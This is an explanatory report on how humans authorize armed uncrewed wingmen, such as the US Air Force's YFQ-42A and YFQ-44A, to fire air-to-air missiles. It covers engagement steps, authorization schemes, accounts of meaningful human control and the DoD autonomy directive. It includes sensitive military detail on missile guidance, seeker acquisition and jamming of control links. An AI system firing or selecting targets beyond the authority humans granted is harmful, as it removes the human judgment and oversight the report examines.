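# Engagement Authorization for Armed Uncrewed Wingmen: How Humans Permit a Robotic Combat Aircraft to Fire

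## Armed uncrewed wingmen and how a long-range air engagement unfolds

An uncrewed wingman is a combat aircraft with no crew aboard that flies in a team led by a human, usually the pilot of a crewed fighter. The name comes from fighter practice, in which a second pilot flies near a leader, watches for threats and attacks the targets that the leader assigns. Software flies the uncrewed version, and the human leader directs it. Some of these aircraft now carry air-to-air missiles and need permission to fire at a target from a person with the authority to give it. Military planners call this permission engagement authorization.

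Fighter pilots already work under such permissions, but with an uncrewed wingman, nobody is in the aircraft that fires. Its leader may be tens of kilometres away, flying another jet. Most modern air combat takes place beyond visual range, so the leader may know the target only as a symbol on a display, based on sensors and data links. A person can give permission seconds before the aircraft fires, or hours before anyone has detected the target. Earlier permission lets the aircraft shoot sooner, but the person giving it can know less about the specific target.

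### The aircraft, its weapon and its software

The US Air Force calls its uncrewed wingmen Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a name that covers both the program and the aircraft it buys. CCAs are designed to fly beside crewed aircraft, and Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026) describes them as jet-powered and semi-autonomous. The older MQ-9 Reaper, by contrast, is a propeller-driven drone that a crew on the ground flies by remote control.

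Two companies build the first batch, Increment 1. General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril makes the YFQ-44A Fury. (The Y marks a prototype; the production aircraft are the FQ-42A and FQ-44A.) Both have fired the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile about 3.7 metres long that American fighters have carried for decades. According to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026), the Fury has no internal weapons bay and carries its weapons under its wings, while the Vengeance can carry them inside or outside. A missile inside the fuselage adds nothing to the aircraft's radar signature, so a Vengeance carrying its missiles internally can get closer to an enemy before radar detects it. However, an enemy can jam the aircraft's radio link to its leader most easily at close range.

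Two layers of software fly the aircraft. Flight autonomy software handles the basic or preplanned work of taking off, holding a flight path and landing. Mission autonomy software takes a short direction from a human and works out the complex actions needed to carry it out. The Air Force has set an open standard for the second layer, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, so that it can load any compliant company's software onto any compliant aircraft. The first pairings were Collins Aerospace's Sidekick on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's Hivemind on the YFQ-44A, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026). By June the Air Force had chosen six companies for mission autonomy work, according to an official statement carried by Public TV, an Indian broadcaster. Any limit on where, when or at what the aircraft may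 fire would have to be built into this mission layer as a condition that software can check, and it would have to work the same way in each company's product.

### Who commands it, and from where

So far, operators have given many of the commands from the ground. When General Atomics first flew Sidekick in February 2026, an operator on the ground sent commands for more than four hours and the software turned them into manoeuvres. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril's YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators* describes a later exercise in which the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized group preparing CCAs for service, took over the YFQ-44A from Anduril's staff and ran every sortie.

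CCAs are meant to be commanded from a fighter cockpit. On October 21, 2025, an F-22 pilot controlled a drone in flight over a Nevada test range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The drone was an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics aircraft that stood in for a CCA. The pilot used a tablet connected through an added computing module in the F-22, which lets the Air Force install new software without rebuilding the jet's own systems, as TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* explained. In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot controlled an actual CCA for the first time. The pilot issued what the Air Force called high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A, and its software flew the manoeuvres and performed simulated combat tasks. The F-22 will be the first fighter to work with CCAs,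 and the F-16, F-35A, F-15E and F-15EX are under consideration, according to D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*.

Larger aircraft may also control wingmen later. TWZ's *Air Force's Next Batch Of Collaborative Combat Drones Could Be Less 'Exquisite'* reports that an Air Force general named the B-21 bomber and the E-7 radar aircraft as likely partners for the second batch, Increment 2. A tanker could also fill this role. All three have room for an operator who only manages wingmen, whereas an F-22's single pilot must also fly and survive. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps also want to pass control of their CCAs to one another in flight. A wingman could then have more than one commander in a single sortie, and each handover would have to make clear who may authorize it to fire.

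### Where the American program stands

The first launch came in July 2026, when a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, crews had first flown the aircraft with an inert missile attached to check its handling, then tested the data link between aircraft and weapon and confirmed in simulation that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely. In November, a YFQ-42A fired the same type of missile from its internal bay, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

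Both shots were at simulated aircraft. The July missile was inert, an Air Force spokesperson said in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Breaking Defense (2026) that after launch the missile "was tracking the target." The tests therefore exercised the chain from a human command to a guided missile in flight, but could show little about whether a CCA can find and correctly identify a real aircraft. Foreign programs have gone further; Turkey's Kızılelma, a similar drone, has shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile.

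The July launch took place months before any fighter pilot had controlled a CCA in flight, so the order to launch must have come from somewhere other than a fighter cockpit. Anduril described the shot as "beyond-line-of-sight", which normally refers to a radio link through a satellite or other relay. If Anduril meant it that way, the operator could have been far away.

On November 10, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that CCAs running Hivemind had flown in formation and carried out beyond-visual-range tactics against other aircraft, both for the first time.

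The newest event is an exercise called Emerald Flag. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported that by December 3, 2026, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had flown roughly 1,785 miles from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida to take part. They are to join older and newer crewed fighters there in a practice attack on enemy air power. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, who directs operations at the Experimental Operations Unit, said it would be the first live run of a CCA's whole chain of steps. One question he hoped to answer was, "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?" The public may not learn the answer, because the Air Force has told DefenseScoop that it will release only limited details.

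The Air Force awarded production contracts to both companies in June 2026, before completing these tests. Its secretary, Troy Meink, then spoke of buying more than 150 aircraft before the end of the decade. In September he raised the figure to 500 by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). The fiscal 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million to start buying Increment 1 aircraft and about $1.37 billion for further research and development. Up to six Increment 2 designs could go forward from a concept phase that might end by May 2027, Novelly (2026) reported in *Up to six designs could move ahead*. With a fleet of this size, one pilot may have to answer for several armed aircraft at once, which makes authorization a question of workload as well as principle.

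### An engagement, step by step

In an illustrative case with round, invented numbers, an F-22 pilot leads an uncrewed wingman that flies some distance ahead. An unknown aircraft approaches the wingman head-on from 100 kilometres away. The wingman and the unknown aircraft each fly at 300 metres per second, so the gap closes by 600 metres every second. The pilot wants the wingman to be able to launch at 60 kilometres, which leaves about 67 seconds from first detection to launch.

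The first step is to detect the target. A radar sends out pulses of radio energy and times the echoes. The range is half the delay multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo from 100 kilometres away returns after about two-thirds of a millisecond. The direction of the beam gives the bearing, and the shift in the echo's frequency gives the closing speed. Another aircraft can also detect the target and send its position to the wingman over a data link, a radio network that carries digital messages between aircraft. The wingman then doesn't have to transmit with its own radar, which would reveal its presence.

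A single echo gives only one position. To track the target, a computer combines successive detections to estimate where the object is, how fast it is moving and where it will be next. The estimate gets worse with every second without a new detection. When two aircraft each have a track, their computers must also work out whether both tracks belong to the same object. If they get this wrong, a human may approve an attack on one aircraft while the wingman's missile receives the coordinates of another.

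The team must then identify the object as friendly, hostile or neutral, and by type if possible, a step the military calls combat identification. A radar track alone is not enough, because an airliner and a bomber can fly at the same height and speed.

The next step is the decision, where authorization takes effect. A human or software must decide whether the team may attack this target, whether it should, and with which aircraft and when. If a human approves each shot, the approval uses up part of the 67 seconds, and every ten seconds of thought bring the two aircraft 6 kilometres closer together. If a commander gave permission in advance, software only has to check that the track meets the commander's conditions, which takes almost no time. For the CCA, the Air Force states that a human operator makes every decision to release a weapon. General Dale White, who manages the program's portfolio,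 added that the aircraft can run the "weapon employment sequence" autonomously within parameters that the pilot defines. Many of the schemes differ in how much those parameters may contain.

To launch, the aircraft passes the target's position and velocity to the missile, opens its weapons bay if it has one, and releases the missile. On a long flight, the AIM-120's rocket motor burns out well before the end. The missile then coasts and loses speed with every turn, which is one reason a late launch or a poor track can make it miss.

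The team then supports the missile. The AIM-120's own radar is too small to find a target 60 kilometres away, so at first the missile uses its internal motion sensors to steer towards where it calculates the target will be, while the launching aircraft sends corrections by data link. If the missile averages 1,000 metres per second and its radar can take over 15 kilometres from the target, the supported part of the flight lasts about 35 seconds. If the target turned sharply to one side just after launch and no correction arrived, it would by then be nearly 15 kilometres from its predicted position, and the missile would probably miss.

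The link between the pilot and the wingman is separate from the link between the wingman and its missile. Jamming can cut the first without cutting the second, and the wingman could then keep guiding a missile that the pilot can no longer influence.

In the last stage, a small radar in the missile's nose, called the seeker, switches on, locks onto an object and steers the missile towards it without further help, whether or not it is the intended target. This stage takes about 11 seconds in the example. Engineers class the AIM-120 as a fire-and-forget missile for this reason, although over long distances it relies on corrections from the launching aircraft until this point. If the aircraft stops sending corrections earlier, the missile is less likely to hit the intended target, but it does not turn back. It flies on to the predicted position and may lock onto another aircraft there.

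Finally, the team must assess the result. Nobody sees the explosion at this range, so the evidence is usually indirect, such as a track that slows, falls or vanishes. A pilot who dives away can produce a similar track. If the target seems to have survived, the team has to decide whether to fire again and whether the first permission covers a second missile.

### Ways of giving permission

Militaries have several ways to authorize an engagement, and a commander can combine them. Under per-shot consent, a human approves each weapons release against a named target. Under a veto scheme, the aircraft announces a shot and fires unless a human objects in time. Pre-delegated authority is permission to fire, subject to stated conditions, given before anyone knows the particular target. Commanders usually express it through rules of engagement, which are orders stating when, where, against whom and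 how force may be used. A weapons control status is an air defense order of hold, tight or free that sets how sure a shooter must be of a target's identity before firing. An engagement zone is a defined volume of airspace in which a given kind of weapon or shooter may engage. A kill box is a three-dimensional area in which forces may attack surface targets for a set time without further coordination. A target-class restriction limits the aircraft to attacking certain kinds of object, such as cruise missiles or other uncrewed aircraft.

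## What it means for a human to exercise judgment over a shot

All of these ways of giving permission involve a human, so we learn little from hearing that a human decided. A pilot who approves one missile against one aircraft has made a decision, and so has a general who signs an order letting a dozen wingmen fire at anything that crosses a line. They differ in how much each thought about the aircraft that the missile eventually hit.

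Judgment here means a conclusion that a person reaches, by weighing information, about whether to fire. Five questions measure how much of it went into a particular shot:

1. Is a human considering this particular target, or only a description that the target happens to fit?
2. How old is the judgment when the weapon fires?
3. What information did the human have?
4. Could the human realistically have refused?
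5. Can the human still withdraw the decision?

A pilot who approves an attack on one track considers a particular target, while a commander who permits attacks on any aircraft that leaves a certain airfield tonight considers only a description and cannot know which aircraft will fit it. Some permissions fall in between, as when a pilot approves an attack on a formation of four after looking at the group but not at each member.

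The age of a judgment matters because the facts can change. Little is likely to change in the ten seconds after a pilot approves a shot, but over four hours, airlines may reroute flights and a friendly squadron may divert through the area. An old judgment is still sound if nothing relevant has changed, but a person or a machine has to check whether anything has.

To judge a shot beyond visual range, a pilot needs to see the evidence that an aircraft is hostile. The display might show, for example, that it took off from an enemy base, that its radar matches a known fighter and that it has not answered a friend-or-foe signal. If the display shows only the label "hostile", the pilot can accept or reject the identification but can hardly assess it. The pilot also needs to know what else is flying nearby and how the missile will behave if it loses its target.

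A person needs authority, time, a working link and some grounds for doubt to refuse a shot. A useful test is whether they would have said no if the track had been an airliner. Someone who would have approved anything has not exercised judgment, even if they had a prominent "reject" button. The test is harder to pass under a veto scheme, because the shot goes ahead if jamming blocks the pilot's objection.

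A pilot can withdraw permission until launch if the link works. After launch, nobody can recall an AIM-120, whether a wingman or a crewed fighter fired it. The schemes therefore differ mainly in how long a human has to stop the shot.

A judgment can be strong on one of the five answers and weak on another, and no formula combines them into a score. For example, a person may decide shortly before the shot with almost no information, or may decide carefully but hours earlier.

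### Judgment, control and supervision

Control is the power to make events follow a decision. A pilot may correctly judge that the wingman should hold fire but be unable to stop it because an enemy is jamming the link. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of UN talks on autonomous weapons, the British delegation said that humans make the judgments the law requires and armed forces put those judgments into effect through measures of control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the same meeting that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require humans to control its effects in a specific attack.

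Supervision means watching a system while keeping the ability to step in. A pilot could supervise three wingmen for an hour without making a decision about any shot. Many writers treat supervision as part of control. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) defines meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. It contrasts this with command, which in Australian military doctrine covers responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, whereas control concerns carrying out orders.

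Causal involvement is weaker than any of these. Both the person who launches a missile and the technician who loaded it are part of the cause. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that someone can be present and able to influence events but lack the information, options or understanding of the machine needed to do so sensibly.

Finally, accountability means having to answer for the result. An air force can assign it by regulation to an officer who never considered the target, so naming a responsible person does not prove that anyone exercised judgment. Lawyers and philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for the problem of whether such an officer can fairly be blamed.

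Diplomats have disagreed over these words for years, and no treaty is likely to define them soon. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for lawful use. In 2026 the group's chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead. Israel welcomed the change because it thought the older phrase suggested continuous human control over a weapon's operation. Türkiye later stated its understanding that the references to control and judgment in the group's final report set no new legal standard, according to another United Nations transcript. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that on November 21, 2026, states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal force remains open.

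### A careless approval and a careful delegation

Two invented cases show how far these things can come apart.

In the first case, a wingman asks to fire at a named track while the pilot is dodging an enemy missile. The pilot taps "approve" within a second, without reading the message, and would have tapped it whatever the message contained.

In the second case, a commander at an air operations center spends four hours studying a stretch of sea. She checks airline schedules, friendly flight plans and intelligence about an enemy airfield. She then authorizes wingmen to attack any jet that leaves that airfield and crosses a certain line between 2 and 4 a.m. She goes off duty at 10 p.m., and a wingman fires at 3:30 a.m.

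| | Pilot who approves unread | Commander who delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Particular target? | The message names one, but the pilot does not consider it | No, only a description |
| Age of judgment | The tap is seconds old, but no judgment lies behind it | At least five and a half hours |
| Information | Full track data on the display, all unread | A great deal about the area, nothing about this aircraft |
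| Could refuse? | One tap would do it, but the pilot would have approved anything | She could have withheld the order, but not this shot |
| Can withdraw? | Until launch | Only by cancelling the order, which she is no longer there to do |

The Air Force's assurance that a human operator makes every decision to release a weapon would cover the pilot in the first case but not the commander in the second. Yet the commander thought harder than the pilot and better understood what could go wrong. Her narrower weakness is that she is not there to learn new facts about the target. If the jet carried an enemy pilot who was trying to defect, she might well have spared it had she known, but it would still fit her description. The pilot in the first case was there but learned nothing. Both people caused the shot and may have to answer for it.

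### Three accounts of meaningful human control

The careless pilot lacks what is usually called meaningful human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36, a British campaign group, with bringing the phrase to the centre of the debate. American policy instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". In 2013 Article 36 listed three requirements: adequate information, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability. Since then almost everyone has endorsed some version of the idea, partly because it leaves so much undefined.

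Roff and Moyes (2021), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a paper first written for a diplomatic meeting in 2016, start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and a human who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, without awareness, does not supply that control. They then name four elements that strengthen control:

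- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the setting
- timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention
- accountability to some standard.

Roff and Moyes's most demanding claim is that humans must exercise this judgment at the tactical level of war, the level of individual fights, rather than at the operational or strategic level. Under their requirement, a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a new human order, and orders from higher levels do not suffice. They infer this from Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires precautions from those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. The inference is open to dispute, since people may plan an attack well before it happens.

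A pilot who reads the track data and approves one air-to-air missile meets Roff and Moyes's standard, provided the pilot understands how the wingman and missile behave, but the commander's overnight order does not. Cases between these two depend largely on what counts as one attack. Roff and Moyes accept that an attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and admit that nobody has fixed how far apart these may be in space or time. A pilot's order to engage four fighters flying together could be one attack. Permission to fire on anything hostile across a whole sea for two hours seems to stretch the term in the way they warn against. According to a later essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, their account never required physical control over the weapon, and human control includes the procedures and doctrine that people build around its use.

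In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) look at how militaries use weapons today and ask what the accepted cases share. They find three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the action is lawful. Third, designers have tested the weapon and instructors have trained the operators well enough to ensure effective control.

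They count a pilot as in control of a beyond-visual-range missile shot, one of their own examples, even though sensors and computers supply everything the pilot knows, a computer guides the missile, and the pilot may have only seconds to decide. They contrast this pilot with a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on, which is close to what the careless pilot does.

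Horowitz and Scharre work from existing practice, so they can reject standards that no one could meet. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars critical of autonomous weapons, called for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting an attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that no one can stop a stone after throwing it. Under the committee's standard, an ordinary fighter pilot firing an AIM-120 would lack meaningful control.

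But a definition drawn from current practice will approve that practice, so it can't show whether the practice involves enough human judgment. At least 30 countries use automated defenses against incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft, and Horowitz and Scharre count these systems as under human control. People set the rules for the systems, switch them on and watch them, but don't have to approve each shot. Horowitz and Scharre also cite the American Patriot air defense system's shooting down of two friendly aircraft in 2003 as a real example of an error for which it may be hard to hold any human responsible. Their think tank, CNAS (2015), told diplomats that it was describing how humans exercise control, not recommending that states adopt the concept.

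Under their account, an informed pilot could clearly approve a shot by an uncrewed wingman. The commander's order might also be sufficient if someone supervised the wingman and the order was based on enough information to establish that attacks under it would be lawful.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build their account on the philosophy of free will. The philosophers Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is truly their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first condition, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend these two conditions to a human and a machine acting together.

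The first, tracking, requires the whole system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They explain this with a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. The system would indicate that an aircraft is hostile if it were hostile, and would not if it weren't. The system must then act as the humans' reasons require. One correct result is little evidence that a system meets this standard. They describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. A wingman that treats every aircraft without a friend-or-foe reply as hostile could make the same kind of mistake. Even if it hit a real enemy, it would also have fired at a friendly jet with a broken transponder, so it was not tracking what its commander cared about.

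The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system both understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold him or her to account for its effects. Suppose a wingman's programmers know that its software confuses two types of aircraft but consider firing decisions the pilot's responsibility, while the pilot accepts that responsibility but overestimates the software. The system fails the condition because no single person meets both requirements. This is a practical worry for the CCA program, which buys its aircraft and mission software from different companies and will put a pilot from another organisation in charge.

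Unlike Roff and Moyes, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require a human decision close to the moment of firing. The reasons that a system tracks may even be those of designers or lawmakers. The commander's order could therefore give her meaningful human control if the wingman would reliably hold fire whenever her reasons called for it, but it would not do so with the defector in the air. Oddly, a shot that the careless pilot approved blindly could still be under meaningful human control on their account, if the software tracked human reasons well and someone else understood it and answered for it. Roff and Moyes would deny this, and Horowitz and Scharre's first component rules it out too, unless another human had made the informed decision.

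### Whether earlier judgment counts as fully

Many officers would say that the commander in the second case did what a responsible human should do. She had time, staff and intelligence, while a pilot in combat has seconds and a symbol on a display. On this view, humans should exercise judgment where the conditions are best, and that judgment should count in full. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute a version of this argument to the scholar Roorda, who holds that commanders keep control of autonomous weapons by following NATO's targeting procedures, even if no operator takes part in the attack itself.

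Several governments agree. Israel said at the 2026 talks that people can exercise judgment through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon. The United Kingdom warned against focusing too narrowly on one point in a weapon's life cycle. Singapore said that in air defense, when threats arrive within seconds, a human is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully.

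Hepworth and colleagues would replace meaningful human control altogether with what they call meaningful human command. They model it on mission command, which most Western militaries say they follow. In mission command, a leader states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to choose the means. A machine would receive orders in much the same way.

The comparison is flawed because a human subordinate adds a second judgment to the commander's. A fighter pilot ordered to shoot down any aircraft that crosses a line still considers each one, and may hold fire if it is behaving strangely. A commander can write a short order because she relies on this judgment. Hepworth and colleagues' own table of command principles, which draws on earlier work, lists mutual trust as inapplicable to machines, and shared understanding, commander's intent and disciplined initiative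 as only partly applicable. Longer planning would not replace the subordinate's judgment, because a commander at 10 p.m. cannot know who will be flying the jet that takes off at 3 a.m.

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, accepts that humans need not decide at every step. But she argues that earlier judgment can be so remote from the outcome that it no longer serves its purposes, such as safety or the ability to hold someone responsible. At a minimum, we must be able to cite human judgment as a key part of both the explanation and the justification of what happened.

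Her argument concerns software built on large language models, which can break a commander's goal into smaller goals and reorder them as the situation changes. It applies most strongly to an order such as "protect the tanker", which would leave the software to work out what counts as a threat. It applies much less to fixed conditions that the software only checks. The jet left that airfield and crossed that line, and the commander had decided that wingmen should attack such jets, so her order explains the shot quite well. Whether it justifies the shot depends on how well her description picked out the aircraft she had in mind.

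Earlier judgment can therefore count in full on some matters, such as whether a mission is worth its risks. That does not depend on which aircraft turns up, and a commander with hours to think will usually settle it better than a pilot. But nobody can settle in advance whether the aircraft that turns up is one the order was meant for. The danger of shooting the wrong aircraft is smallest when few innocent aircraft could fit the order's description. The expert group's draft lists several ways to narrow that description, including limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes a similar test based on time, geography and discernment. The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. A fighter meets that condition, but an airliner becomes a military target only through its use, which can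 change between the order and the shot.

A late decision has limits too. A pilot's final check helps only if the pilot knows something the order did not allow for and has time to act on it. A pilot who, ten seconds before launch, sees only the same "hostile" label the software is using can do little except agree.

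## How United States policy classifies each scheme

US policy does not prohibit an uncrewed wingman from selecting its own targets. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons mainly by whether a person or software selects the target, and senior officials must approve some of the weapons that use software to do so. An aircraft carrying the same missile can therefore change category if the Air Force changes how people authorize its shots.

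### Which version of the directive applies

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012. The latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. It differed little in substance from the original, according to Lawfare, but clarified which weapons need extra scrutiny.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered another update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, and required annual reviews after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. The memorandum defines general terms such as "controllability", but not autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. It directs officials to remove unnecessary barriers to adopting AI and to ensure that people can monitor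 and correct AI systems, so the update could loosen the rules, tighten them, or do both.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary that the short deadline might not leave time to analyse the risks. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

By early December, three months after the deadline, no new version had appeared publicly. In August the Department of War's online list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still gave January 2023 as the date of 3000.09. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a new text without publishing it. By law it must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026), but that briefing can stay private. This section therefore applies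 the 2023 text.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that designers must make these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The judgment of commanders counts as well as that of operators. The rule covers the use of force in general and does not mention a separate judgment about each target.

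The glossary doesn't define the phrase. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, reads the rule as requiring people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. On her reading, a person could assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

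Many people, including some in the Pentagon, believe that the directive requires a human in the loop, which usually means that the weapon cannot fire until a person approves. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against small drones, said that existing policy required a human to authorize the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* replied that he was "simply wrong". In June 2026 a Defense Department official still told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), that a human operator had always been in the loop under the directive.

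The 2023 directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop." It defines a kind of weapon that fires without further human intervention and sets out how a military service can get permission to build and field one, so it does not ban such weapons.

The Air Force's assurance that a human makes every decision to release a CCA's weapons thus reflects a policy choice for the program. The Air Force could later propose a different one, and the directive would determine who had to approve it.

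The directive also requires anyone who authorizes or operates these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The pilot who taps "approve" without reading the message would break this rule, even though the wingman would be in the category that gets the least scrutiny. The commander who authorizes overnight attacks and goes off duty might comply with it while using wingmen in the most heavily scrutinized category.

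### Who selects the target

The categories depend on target selection, which the directive defines as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement.

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from a person. The category also covers operator-supervised systems, although many accounts present them as a halfway stage. A supervised system is designed to let operators stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, but it can engage targets without their approval.

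A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to fire only at individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Software may still find, track and identify possible targets, suggest them to the operator, rank the selected ones, decide when to fire and guide the missile at the end of its flight. General White's remark that a CCA can run its "weapon employment sequence" autonomously within the pilot's parameters therefore fits either category. The aircraft is semi-autonomous if the parameters are a list of tracks that the pilot has picked, and autonomous if they are a description and software looks for aircraft that match it.

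A specific target group is a "discrete group of potential targets", and the directive's examples include a particular flight of enemy aircraft. Just Security infers from the examples that a broad class such as "any armored vehicle" might not qualify. The glossary explicitly excludes both general classes of targets and specific types, such as one model of aircraft, but does not specify how large, spread out or long-lived a group can be.

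The definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets itself, but semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to attack only targets a person has selected. A wingman whose software could choose targets, but which the Air Force intended to attack only targets a pilot had selected, seems to fit both. The approval rules favour intention, since a semi-autonomous weapon needs no senior review if the military does not intend it to work autonomously in any mode.

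Anduril, which makes the YFQ-44A, also makes the Altius drones, which Just Security reports can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission by themselves. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack. An outsider examining such an aircraft could not tell its policy category from the hardware, and perhaps not from the software either.

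A weapon's intended use has some effect in the field, because the combatant commanders, who lead American forces in each region, must use the weapon as it was approved, whether as autonomous or semi-autonomous. A commander in the Pacific who ran short of pilots could not simply let a semi-autonomous wingman choose its own targets.

### Where fire-and-forget missiles fit

The directive classes missiles such as the AIM-120 as semi-autonomous, even though the seeker locks onto an object after launch and nobody confirms that it is the right one. This classification applies only if users follow tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the seeker's acquisition basket when it switches on. The basket is the region in which the seeker can find something to lock onto.

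Suppose, with invented figures, that a seeker can look 10 degrees to either side and switches on 15 kilometres from the target. Its basket would be about 5 kilometres wide at the target's distance. If the missile received no corrections, a target that turned sharply to one side at 300 metres per second would leave the basket in about nine seconds. A friendly aircraft 2 kilometres from the target would be inside the basket from the start. Good procedure therefore means keeping the target's track up to date, sending the missile corrections and not firing when other aircraft are too close to the target.

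The directive sets no minimum probability, so a missile can stay in the semi-autonomous category even when pilots fire it in crowded skies, as long as procedures exist and people follow them. The missile's category also depends on who selected the target before launch, not on whether an F-22 or a wingman carries it. The glossary defines an operator as a person, so the wingman's software cannot be the operator that selects the target.

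### The schemes, one at a time

A pilot who consents to a shot at one specific aircraft has selected an individual target, so the wingman is semi-autonomous, even if its software found the aircraft, identified it as hostile and recommended the attack. The glossary definition does not depend on how carefully the pilot considered the recommendation.

Consent to attack a particular flight of aircraft is classified the same way. If four fighters approach together and the pilot marks all four, the wingman may decide which to attack first and when to launch. The directive therefore requires less than per-shot consent, in which the pilot approves each missile. A pilot who orders "attack the four aircraft I have marked" has selected a specific group, while one who orders "attack any Su-35" has specified only a type.

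A veto scheme could make the wingman either semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on who picks the target. If the pilot has already picked it and the countdown only offers a last chance to stop the shot, the wingman is semi-autonomous, because software in a semi-autonomous system may time the shot. If software picks the target and fires unless the pilot objects, the wingman is autonomous. The pilot's silence does not count as selecting the target, because the wingman would also fire if the pilot had never seen the message.

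This second kind of veto scheme may also count as operator-supervised, depending on what the wingman does when the link fails. The definition requires that operators be able to step in even when the weapon system fails, and the glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A wingman that holds fire unless it can confirm that the pilot's link works would fit the definition, but one that fires even when the link is dead would fit badly, because jamming would stop the pilot from intervening when the definition requires that ability. The pilot's objection also has to arrive before launch.

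Permission to attack a class of target within a zone makes the wingman autonomous. An order to destroy any cruise missile in a certain block of airspace for the next two hours identifies no particular missile, and there may be none there yet. Software will select the target when one arrives. Narrower conditions make the order safer but do not change its category. The overnight commander's order to attack jets from one airfield is in the same category because it also describes targets without identifying particular aircraft.

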